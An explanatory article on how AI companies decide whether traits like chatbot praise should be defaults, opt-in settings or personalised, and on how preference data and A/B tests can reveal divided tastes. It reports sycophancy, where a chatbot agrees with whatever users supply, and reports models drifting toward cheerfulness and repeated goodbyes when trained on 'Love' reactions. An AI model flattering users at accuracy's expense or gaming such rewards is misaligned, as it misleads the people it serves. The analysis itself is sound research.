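# Deciding whether a divisive personality trait should be an AI model's default

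## Personality traits, defaults and the ways to offer a choice

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude has personality traits, including how warm or playful it is and how freely it gives praise. Some traits please some users and annoy others. The company behind the assistant can make such a trait the default, leave it off until users ask for it, or have the underlying language model infer who wants it.

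Praise from chatbots is an example of a divisive trait. In June 2026 the technology journalist Becca Caddy wrote in her TechRadar article *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* that chatbots' flattery puts her off, and that she knows of people who have stopped using AI altogether because of the tone. She then talked to people who enjoy it. A woman she calls Claire knew, as Caddy did, that the praise was not real. She found it too sycophantic to trust, but it still gave her a lift, "even as I'm rolling my eyes". Another, Jade, asked a chatbot about a photograph she had taken of the stars outside her bedroom window, and its enthusiastic reply made her a little more excited about being curious.

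Tastes also changed over time. Everyone Caddy interviewed who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a hard period said its encouragement eventually began to sound hollow. Luca found the cheerleading useful while he felt undervalued at work, but later he wondered "am I being love bombed?" and turned the personality settings down. Abbey soured on ChatGPT when she pasted in a conversation and it mistakenly took her boss's side. A handful of interviews cannot show how many users resemble Claire and how many resemble Caddy, but they make it hard to dismiss either reaction as confusion about what the machine is.

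Abbey's complaint differs in kind from Claire's eye-rolling. Abbey had discovered that the chatbot agreed with whatever she gave it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A compliment before a correct answer is only a matter of manner, which a company can reasonably leave to users' taste.

### What a trait is and where a developer sets it

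A trait is one describable feature of how a model comes across that a developer can raise or lower, such as using the person's name or opening a reply by calling the question a great one. The description must be specific enough that anyone can check whether a reply shows the trait. "Nicer" is too vague, because two people who ask for a nicer assistant may want opposite things.

People disagree about which traits are only a matter of manner. In October 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the deletions included "love humanity" and "be curious", which he does not consider stylistic preferences. He has a point, since a less kind model might well treat people differently, besides sounding different. Narrowly described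 traits, like the opening compliment, mostly avoid this problem.

Developers set a model's personality traits through training and through the system prompt. In training, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it habitually behaves a certain way, and that habit carries over to every product that uses the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon and use different versions for different products.

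In May 2025, Anthropic used a system prompt to discourage Claude Opus 4 from praising users. The prompt, reproduced in the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, told the model never to begin by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating, and added, "It skips the flattery and responds directly." OpenAI has adjusted personality through both the system prompt and the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a new system prompt on 22 January 2026 made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI updated the model in both ChatGPT and the API that other businesses use, and described the resulting tone as more measured and grounded.

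Training can also produce a trait that nobody intended. The blog post *OpenAI's Goblins* describes how several versions of ChatGPT's models started mentioning goblins unprompted, even calling code bugs "classic little goblins". OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or various other creatures unless they were absolutely relevant. An instruction like this works only where the prompt applies, so a business running the same model under its own instructions would presumably still have seen the unprompted mentions of goblins.

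A model can also learn to praise users from preference data, which are records of which response people chose from two or more. Suppose a company shows raters pairs of replies that are identical except for an opening compliment, and the raters pick the complimentary version 60 times in 100. The data for the next stage of training now favor compliments, even though nobody at the company decided that its assistant should flatter people.

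That stage uses a reward model: a model that the developer trains on preference data to score responses, and whose scores then guide the assistant's further training. In the usual formulation, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points for the compliment. The developer then trains the assistant toward responses that score highly. Because the compliment adds about 0.4 points no matter who is asking, the assistant learns to give it widely, including to people who would have sided with the other 40 raters. How widely depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the score. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that training on human feedback can contribute to sycophancy in this way, by pushing systems toward user satisfaction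 and positivity.

### Default, opt-in setting and personalization

A default is how the model behaves when neither the user nor a developer building on the model has asked for anything else. No company can avoid having one, because a reply either opens with a compliment or does not. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for code without saying whether to explain it. OpenAI considers it impractical for the model to work out an answer from broad principles each time, and thinks this would make the model less predictable for users. So the company writes down an answer in advance and lets people change it. At one stage OpenAI had also written down a default temperament, which its *sharing the latest model spec* describes as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

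With an opt-in setting, a trait stays off until the user turns it on. The personality controls that ChatGPT gained in December 2025 come close to this. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, they let a user choose more, less or the default amount of traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. They are broader than an opt-in setting, since a user can also turn down a trait that was already there, as Luca did.

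Personalization means that the model adjusts a trait for a user based on what it infers from past chats, ratings or stored facts. The user does not have to use a control or even know that one exists.

If a user asks whether to toast the spices before adding them to a curry, the model gives the same answer under all three arrangements. The only difference is whether it includes a compliment.

| Arrangement | Reply to a new user | What changes the reply |
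|---|---|---|
| Praise in the default | "Great instinct! Yes, give them a minute in a dry pan." | The user tells the model to stop, or turns praise down if a control exists. |
| Praise as an opt-in setting | "Yes, give them a minute in a dry pan." | The user turns praise on, and later replies open with a compliment. |
| Praise through personalization | "Yes, give them a minute in a dry pan." | The user keeps giving high ratings to encouraging replies, and the model starts to add the compliment unasked. |

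New users get a default in every row of the table. With an opt-in setting, the company has made no praise the default and added a switch to turn praise on. Personalization has no information about a user in the first conversation, so the company must still choose how the model begins, and it could as easily have chosen to begin with the compliment. Personalization therefore postpones the choice of a default for some users and leaves it unresolved for the rest.

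A company can also let the default vary with the situation, so that the model is playful in chat and plain in code. The same person may want a joke when asking about spices and none when asking why a program keeps crashing. Unlike personalization, this approach treats everybody in the same situation alike and needs no history of the user. A company can set some of the variation by giving each product its own system prompt, but the model has to infer the rest from the conversation. OpenAI has been training and prompting for that, and it presented both of its early 2026 changes to GPT-5.2 Instant as improvements in fitting tone to context. A varying default cannot settle a disagreement within one situation, since Caddy and Jade could send in the same photograph of the night sky and want different replies.

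OpenAI's rules also distinguish between asking and hinting. Under the 2025 Spec, users and developers can override some defaults only by explicitly saying so. Other defaults, which OpenAI calls guidelines, can also be overridden by contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned swearing. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision keeps this division. An opt-in setting relies on explicit requests and personalization relies on hints, so the category a company assigns to a trait partly determines who may change it and how. A few things, above all honesty, are not meant to change to suit a user's inferred tastes.

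A model can easily read too much into a user's hints. Someone who asks for a pep talk before a job interview has not asked for pep talks in general. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes two rules in the new Spec that address this. The model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher authority.

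### Personality and personalization

Product menus mix up personality, which is how a model comes across, and personalization, which is how it adapts to one person. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a model can have a personality without personalization, and the reverse is also possible. Anthropic's instruction against flattery gave Claude the same trait for every user. Meta's assistant can remember that a user is vegan and stop suggesting omelettes, which changes the content of its advice but not its manner. They overlap when a system uses what it has gathered about a person to change how it sounds, as in the Forum's example of a system that puts on an English accent because the user's internet address points to London.

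The term "personalization" is used inconsistently, which can cause confusion. The Forum counts settings as a method of personalization, and ChatGPT puts its controls for warmth and emoji in a menu called Personalization. But users choose their settings themselves, whereas an assistant that becomes chattier without telling them has made the choice for them by inference. Inference can also misjudge users, who may not know why the tone has changed, while the main problem with settings is that some users never find them.

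### What rides on the default

Companies often compare candidate defaults with an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do or say. To test praise, a company might give one group an assistant that opens with compliments and another group the same assistant without them, then compare ratings, survey answers or how many people return the following week. Because the company assigns users at random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the praise, so it can attribute a difference between them to the praise once it has allowed for chance. An A/B test can also show the effects of repeated exposure, which preference data usually miss. A rater compares two replies side by side, but a user in an A/B test can use one version for weeks and may tire of compliments that were pleasant at first. The choice of measure matters,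 because return visits benefit the company whether or not they benefit the user.

OpenAI sets at least one default by experiment and lets users override it. In January 2026 it cut the standard time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It made another small cut in February based on testing. OpenAI attributes such changes to "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed. Users who want longer reasoning can select it.

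Defaults matter because a leading assistant now serves over a billion people, most of whom probably never state a preference about its manner. If one user in a hundred dislikes opening compliments, that is ten million people out of a billion, and if a tenth of them find the control and use it, nine million still receive the compliments. Leaving praise out also has a drawback, though it is harder to notice. A user irritated by compliments knows what to complain about, but someone like Jade, given a flat description of the constellations, would have no particular reason to suspect that a more cheerful version was available.

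It is also hard for a company to tell why a user has never touched the settings. The user may be content or indifferent, may not know that the settings exist, or may be about to leave, like the people Caddy mentions who gave up on AI over its tone. This matters more now that OpenAI has retired most of its style rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style is instead meant to adapt to what people prefer. When a user has expressed no preference and their conversations reveal little, the model has little to adapt to, so that user gets the manner set by training and the system prompt.

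## Checking whether people really disagree about a trait

Suppose a company shows 1,000 people two replies that are identical except that one opens with a compliment, and 500 people choose each. This could be a split reaction, meaning a stable division in which some people like the trait and others dislike it, or it could be that nobody cares about compliments and everyone picked at random. A setting for praise would be useful only in the first case.

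Besides indifference, several other things can make raters look divided about a trait when they aren't. Some raters may have clicked through the pairs without reading them. Others may have interpreted the same compliment differently. One person might reject "Great instinct!" because it sounds sarcastic to him, while another picks it because it sounds kind, even though both would welcome praise that was plainly sincere. Raters may also agree that they want different things for different tasks. If everyone likes compliments on poems and dislikes them on bug reports, a test with equal numbers of each will come out even, although no two people disagree.

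### Asking each person more than once

Companies that run taste tests have the same problem. An article in Quirk's, a market-research magazine, explains that a result near 50–50 could mean either that groups of people have different tastes or that people notice no difference between the products. It recommends giving each person the same unlabeled pair a second time. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a marketing paper, also treats choices as random when people cannot tell two products apart, and compares ways of giving each person several trials in one session.

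The method also works for a personality trait. Before experimenting on live users, the company takes a set of ordinary replies and writes a second version of each that differs only in the trait. It shows each person many of these pairs, because someone who dislikes one compliment may only dislike its wording, and it shuffles which version appears on the left. Some days later it shows each person some of their pairs again. The pairs come from several tasks, such as coding, cooking and personal advice, and everyone sees some from each task. If different people judged different tasks, a difference in their answers could come from the people rather than the tasks.

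Say each rater judges 10 pairs, and the company counts how often each rater chooses the version with the compliment. If all the raters are indifferent, each count is like the number of heads in 10 coin tosses. The average is 5, and the variance (the average squared distance from 5) is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

If half the raters choose the compliment 90 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 10 per cent of the time, the average is still 5. But the counts now center on 9 in one group and 1 in the other. Both centers are 4 away from the average, which contributes 4² = 16 to the variance. Chance variation within each group adds 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9, for a total of 16.9.

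| | Everyone indifferent | Two equal camps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of "compliment" choices | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 16.9 |
| Raters with a count of 0–2 or 8–10 | 11% | 93% |
| Same choice when a pair is repeated | 50% | 82% |

More generally, let p be a rater's own probability of choosing the trait, and let m be the average of p over all raters. If each rater judges n pairs, the variance of the counts is

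n × m(1 − m) + n(n − 1) × Var(p).

The first term is what coin-tossing alone would produce, and the second measures how much people differ. If a survey asks each person about only one pair (n = 1), the second term is zero, so the survey cannot detect opposing camps, however many people it asks.

The company needs to plot the counts to see how tastes are distributed, because different distributions can produce similarly high variances. If 60 per cent of raters are indifferent and the rest divide equally between the two camps, the variance is about 8.3. If tastes are spread evenly from people who never choose the compliment to people who always do, it is 10. The first distribution has a large hump in the middle of the plot and a small one at each end, while the second is flat.

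Careless raters can look indifferent to the trait. Someone who clicks at random gets a count near 5, and so does someone who always clicks on the left, provided the company has shuffled the sides. The company can find these raters by including a few pairs in which one reply is plainly wrong. Someone who doesn't care about compliments will still reject the wrong reply, but someone who isn't reading will choose it about half the time.

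*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an attempt to distinguish careless reading from differences in taste. Seven students of English and psychology each compared 60 pairs of short stories by AI models, without knowing which model had written which. On average, two readers chose the same story 51.9 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. The readers had not rushed, though, as their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven agreed, but this is weaker evidence of careful reading, since all seven would agree on about one pair in 60 by chance.

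The best evidence of real taste in that study is how strongly individual readers leaned one way. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering. One reader preferred that story 80 per cent of the time and another 36.7 per cent. Someone choosing at random over 60 pairs would pick it between about 37 and 63 per cent of the time in 19 cases out of 20, so luck is unlikely to explain the first reader's result, though it might explain the second's. Each reader saw each pair only once, so nobody knows whether they would have made the same choices a week later. Readers also could not call a tie, which, according to the paper, may have made indifference look like preference.

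### Seeing the same thing and wanting something else

The seven readers also seemed to care about different qualities. Two gave more weight to how engaging and authentic a story was, while others considered nearly everything on the list. Two people can see the same differences between two replies and still choose opposite ones, which is what a split reaction requires. If they see different things in the replies, the company learns mostly about its wording.

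In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which responses judges preferred separately from which attributes they saw in them. Most of their work concerns AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of human raters. They gave 21 AI judges 50,013 pairs of responses. For each pair, a judge picked an overall winner and also decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed about the attributes in 85.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 91.9 per cent when they picked the same winner. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful.

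The 85.9 per cent figure somewhat overstates agreement. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, which removes many of the doubtful cases. They also dropped two judges that strongly favored the response in one position. With those two included, agreement was 83.6 per cent.

They then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's overall choices from its attribute judgments. When they split each judge's data in half and fitted the formula to each half, the two sets of weights nearly matched, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 would be a perfect match. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.609 on average, and one judge, Gemma-3-27B, weighted empathy above correctness. Each judge was consistent with itself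 but differed from the others, which is the pattern to look for in people too.

There is less evidence about people. Seven human raters judged 21 cases that Cao and colleagues had picked because models disagreed about them. The raters agreed on the winner 57.6 per cent of the time and on the attributes 92.8 per cent. This fits the pattern in the AI judges, but the set is too small and selective to show how common the pattern is.

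Perceptions did differ for some attributes. When AI judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time. Whether a compliment sounds sincere could well be just as open to interpretation, so it is worth asking raters which reply seems warmer as well as which they prefer. If they cannot agree on which is warmer, the company should rewrite the pair before counting anyone's preference.

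### What existing preference data show

All this testing costs money, and AI companies already have a lot of preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) is the fullest study of disagreement in such data. It examines two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked whether their favorite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, as though they were faulty, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

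They called a pair divided if raters favored different responses and at least some of the preferences were more than slight. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24 per cent. They read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, and three of them then labeled 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

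| Cause | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | What "Pretend you are a postgresql server" asks for | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How to lay out a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better | 14% | 22% |
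| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or decline it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to push back on a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
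| Errors | Whether a response contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influenced over 75 per cent of the disagreements. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. These causes are plausible, but a sensible reason for a disagreement does not prove that each rater would make the same choice again. Four raters choosing by coin toss would also disagree on seven pairs out of eight, on average. Pairs in which raters called opposite responses significantly better are stronger evidence of real disagreement, because people who do not care seldom say that. Those pairs made up 11 per cent of MultiPref and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2. The study's ten causes do not include warmth, praise or humor, so it offers little help with traits like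 those.

Retests are also needed, to show whether each person chooses consistently. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the possible gain from personalization depends on how well a single model for everyone already predicts people's choices and on how consistent each person is. Among the five most active raters in a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, at least one dissented on 49 per cent of the pairs. Yet the majority's choice matched each rater's own 81 to 87 per cent of the time, which leaves little to gain. Dong and colleagues could give no figure for these raters' consistency. The preferences in their other two datasets were perfectly consistent, but only because computers had generated them.

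When the data doesn't show whether people disagree about a trait, reward models are too unreliable to replace asking people. A good reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided and very different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models they trained themselves and with two large ones that were among the best of 2024. They measured how often the gap in scores was smaller for a divided pair than for a pair people agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a range of scores for each response reached 0.58 to 0.65. Models of this second kind might still help a company choose which pairs to ask people about.

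AI judges did no better. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' judge declared a winner in 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 per cent of the divided ones, but in only 42.6 per cent of the pairs that most people had called a tie. So it could often recognize two equally good responses, but it treated divided pairs as though one side were right. On HelpSteer2, it declared a winner a little less often in divided pairs (57.3 per cent) than in pairs on which people agreed (64.6 per cent). *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a more recent example of the problem, in which a panel of AI judges favored the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, though human readers had given those stories only 55.2 per cent of their votes.

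### The same trait in different settings

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand which traits to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the difference between two responses using about four active features out of 32. Another model then put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". They estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. That effect can depend on the setting, and jokes are a good example.

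Flippant jokes made people more likely to prefer a response in the data from Reddit and from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on anonymous models' answers, but less likely to prefer it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. Arena's voters also strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM's raters, who discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked informality more than any other feature compared.

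These datasets differ in both their raters and their topics. If a company pooled them and found an even result for humor, it could not tell whether people had different tastes or whether the same people would want jokes in some contexts and not in others. To find out, it would need a test that gives the same people several tasks.

One of the seven datasets, Community Alignment, follows individual raters, so Movva and colleagues could measure how much people differed on each feature. Raters differed by far the most on whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred them. This preference also seems to persist from one conversation to the next, which a single round of votes could not show. When Movva and colleagues estimated a rater's taste for paragraphs from up to 16 conversations, their predictions of that rater's choices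 in other conversations improved, though only by about 1 per cent.

Raters can only reveal a preference for something that varies between the responses they compare, so the fact that lists came top doesn't mean that people care less about warmth. Community Alignment generated all its responses with one model, prompted for diverse values, so they differ more in topic than in tone. A company that wants to know whether people disagree about praise has to include pairs of responses that differ in how much praise they contain.

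### Measuring a model's personality

Some tools measure personality traits directly. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have an AI model decide which of two responses shows more of a trait, such as confidence or politeness. They then compare its answers with people's choices to see whether people tend to pick the response with more of the trait. Their measure is

strength = (2a − 1) × r,

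where r is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait and a is how often people then choose the one with more of it. If every pair differs by a compliment and people choose the compliment 60 per cent of the time, its strength is 0.2.

In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, the traits that people rewarded most were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11). In PRISM, people favored more polite and less casual language. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts liked the same things, but the experts' preferences were weaker. The preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert judgments and 0.37 in both samples from non-experts. If a test pair compares a reply containing a compliment with a plain one, the company should lengthen the plain reply with a neutral phrase, because the compliment adds length.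 Otherwise, it may mistake a preference for longer replies for a preference for praise.

However, strength is an average over people, so a trait with a strength near zero could be the most divisive one on the list. If half of the people always choose the compliment and half always avoid it, a is 0.5 and the strength is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared.

Findeis and colleagues also use the tool to measure how much of a trait each model has, by comparing its responses with those of other models. They found that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Chatbot Arena was far more verbose and enthusiastic than the one Meta released to the public, and that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models have converged on similar levels of complimenting the user. A company can use such measurements to check whether an update has made its model more flattering than before, or than a competitor's,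 but not to find out which users enjoy the flattery. Benchmarks of model personality, such as AA-PersonalityBench from the testing company Artificial Analysis, have the same limit. A model would get the same score for warmth whether its users adored warmth, hated it or were split.

### Why complaints cannot be counted as votes

Forums have the opposite weakness, since they show what people like and dislike but not how many others agree. If 500 posts complain about compliments and 50 defend them, but annoyed users are 20 times as likely to post as contented ones, then people who like the compliments outnumber those who dislike them by two to one. Nobody knows how much more likely annoyed users really are to post, and the difference presumably changes whenever a company alters its model, because people who have just lost something have a reason to write. Even the protest over OpenAI's withdrawal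 of GPT-4o could not show what share of users wanted it back. People who post may also have unusual tastes, as the Reddit users' fondness for jokes suggests.

Many users complained that GPT-5 read colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced as ChatGPT's default. The seven readers of short stories provided a partial test by comparing the two models' stories without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-5's story in 60.0 or 62.9 per cent of cases, depending on how long the model had reasoned, and chose it as more empathetic in almost 70 per cent. The overall preference could be due to chance, and the complaint may be right about chat, since a model that writes moving fiction may still be curt in conversation. But a company relying on the forums would not have expected readers to find GPT-5's stories more empathetic.

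## What an A/B test shows about a divided reaction

Raters in a taste test judge replies to questions that somebody else asked. A company will usually run an A/B test to find out how compliments affect people using the assistant for their own purposes. It first looks at the average effect, which is the average result among users who got the trait minus the average among users who did not.

Take an invented test in which users rate replies from 1 to 5. Compliments raise the ratings of 60 per cent of users by 0.3 points and lower the ratings of the other 40 per cent by 0.4 points. The average effect is

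0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.02.

With an average effect of 0.02, the trait looks harmless, and the company might well make it the default, although 40 per cent of users would be worse off by 20 times that amount. Testing ten million users would measure the average very precisely, but the company still could not tell whether everyone was nearly indifferent or two large groups had opposite reactions that cancelled out.

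### Why the test cannot count the people who lose out

Each user sees only one version, so the company never learns how the same person would have reacted to the other. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes an A/B test in which half of the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and put off the other half. Kallus proves that, except in degenerate cases, no amount of data from such a test can show which happened.

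The data still limit how many users the trait could have driven away. Suppose the company records whether each user comes back the following week. Let a be the share who return without the trait and b the share who return with it. The share of all users who would have returned without the trait but not with it is at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. If both return rates are 50 per cent, that share could be anywhere from zero to half, a range too wide to be useful.

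Knowing something about the users narrows the range. Suppose half of them use the assistant daily and half occasionally. Compliments cut the return rate of daily users from 90 to 70 per cent and raise that of occasional users from 10 to 30 per cent, so the overall rate stays at 50 per cent. The compliments therefore drive away between 20 and 30 per cent of daily users and between 0 and 10 per cent of occasional users. That amounts to 10 to 20 per cent of all users, even though the average effect is zero.

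The upper limit needs more careful interpretation than the lower one. If every user decided whether to return by a separate coin toss under each version, a quarter of them would count as losing out, even though nobody minded the compliments. The lower limit avoids this problem because it is based on a fall in a whole group's average.

### Looking for the camps

Many companies don't break A/B test results down by group. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, wrote that the most common framework for A/B tests relies on the average effect and cannot detect when a change affects users differently. At Snap, which makes Snapchat, experimenters often break results down by preset groups such as country, age, gender and device type. Cai and Wang (2022), in *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing,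 and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)*, call this manual approach cumbersome and subject to the experimenter's biases.

Preset groups, such as age groups, may have little to do with whether people like a trait such as praise. If 60 per cent of people of every age enjoy compliments, the effect in each age group is +0.02, and the company can't see the division from the breakdown. If 70 per cent of younger users and 50 per cent of older ones enjoy them, the effects are +0.09 and −0.05. The company would then suspect a divided reaction, but it would see a gap of only 0.14 points between the age groups, when the gap between people who enjoy compliments and people who don't is 0.7.

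Estimates for groups are also noisier. A blog post on statistics, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), works out how much noisier. Let N be the number of users and σ the standard deviation of their ratings. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, depends on how many users are behind each average. For the overall effect, the company compares two averages of N/2 users each:

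√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

To compare the effect in two equal groups, it needs four averages of N/4 users each:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the difference between groups is twice that of the overall effect. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so the company needs four times as many users to detect a difference between groups as to detect an overall effect of the same size. The 16 in the post's title applies when the difference is half as large as the overall effect, as when a treatment adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other. If it adds 40 points in one group and nothing in the other, the difference is twice the overall effect, and the company needs no extra users to detect it.

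When users are divided, the two camps' opposing reactions cancel out in the average but not in the difference between the camps. The table shows how many users the invented test would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting each quantity, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of one point.

| What the company tries to detect | Size in points | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on everyone | 0.02 | 78,400 |
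| Difference between younger and older users | 0.14 | 6,400 |
| Difference between the two camps, if it knows who is in each | 0.70 | about 270 |

The company can identify each user's camp by giving users the repeated pairs from the taste test before the experiment starts. If it waits until afterwards, a month of compliments may have changed what users say about compliments.

Trying one grouping after another until one shows a difference is riskier. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant even when there is no real difference, which is why Xie and colleagues designed their method, now in use at Snap, to limit false discoveries. Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall effect has only a 10 per cent chance of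 detecting a difference between groups that is half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too big.

### Letting each user try both versions

A company that cannot guess which users are in which camp can give every user both versions. Half the users get compliments for two weeks and then plain replies for two weeks, and the other half get them in the opposite order. The company can then subtract each person's average rating of the plain replies from their average rating of the complimentary ones.

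As in the taste test, the company can check whether the measured effects vary more from person to person than chance would produce. If everyone rates 20 replies of each kind, and a person's ratings vary from reply to reply with a standard deviation of one point, chance alone gives the measured effects a variance of 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1. The difference between the two camps adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7², or about 0.12. But each person's measured effect would typically be off by about 0.3 points, so the company could detect the camps well before it could tell which one each person is in.

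The first version people use may also affect how they judge the second. Plain replies might seem cold to somebody who has just had two weeks of praise. Because the order is random, the company can check for this by comparing people who started with different versions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a short experiment of this kind in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to discuss a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o, labeled only Model A, B and C. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions on tone. After three exchanges with each, 54.6 per cent of participants most wanted to continue with the affirming version, whichever they had tried first.

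An ordinary A/B test might have reported only that the affirming version won. This study also shows that 45.4 per cent of people chose something else, and the reasons people gave suggest that the two groups wanted different things. People who chose the affirming version were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Each person chose only once, so some of the choices may have been nearly random. Ibrahim and colleagues also varied whether the model took the user's side, which affects the substance of an answer as well as its manner, so their percentages may not apply to a model that compliments the user before giving a correct answer.

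### What each measure rewards

The invented test used ratings from everyone, but most real users never rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to get more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Users give one to roughly 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and ran an A/B test of three versions with at least a million prompts each.

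| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The aggressive version sometimes said "Bye!" turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

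A rise of 28 per cent means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The other 998,720 replies got no heart, and nobody knows how many of their readers found the new tone grating, because a heart records only approval. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so people asking for help with a spreadsheet may have felt differently. The smaller gain is also less certain than it looks, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, though one user can leave many hearts. Even on that assumption, the result was only just statistically significant.

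People press thumbs-down for wrong answers as well as for an irritating tone, and someone like Claire, who rolls her eyes at praise and enjoys it anyway, might press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neither. Side-by-side choices have the advantage of counting everyone who answers equally, however mild their feelings. But they favor whatever is attractive at first sight, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong dislike.

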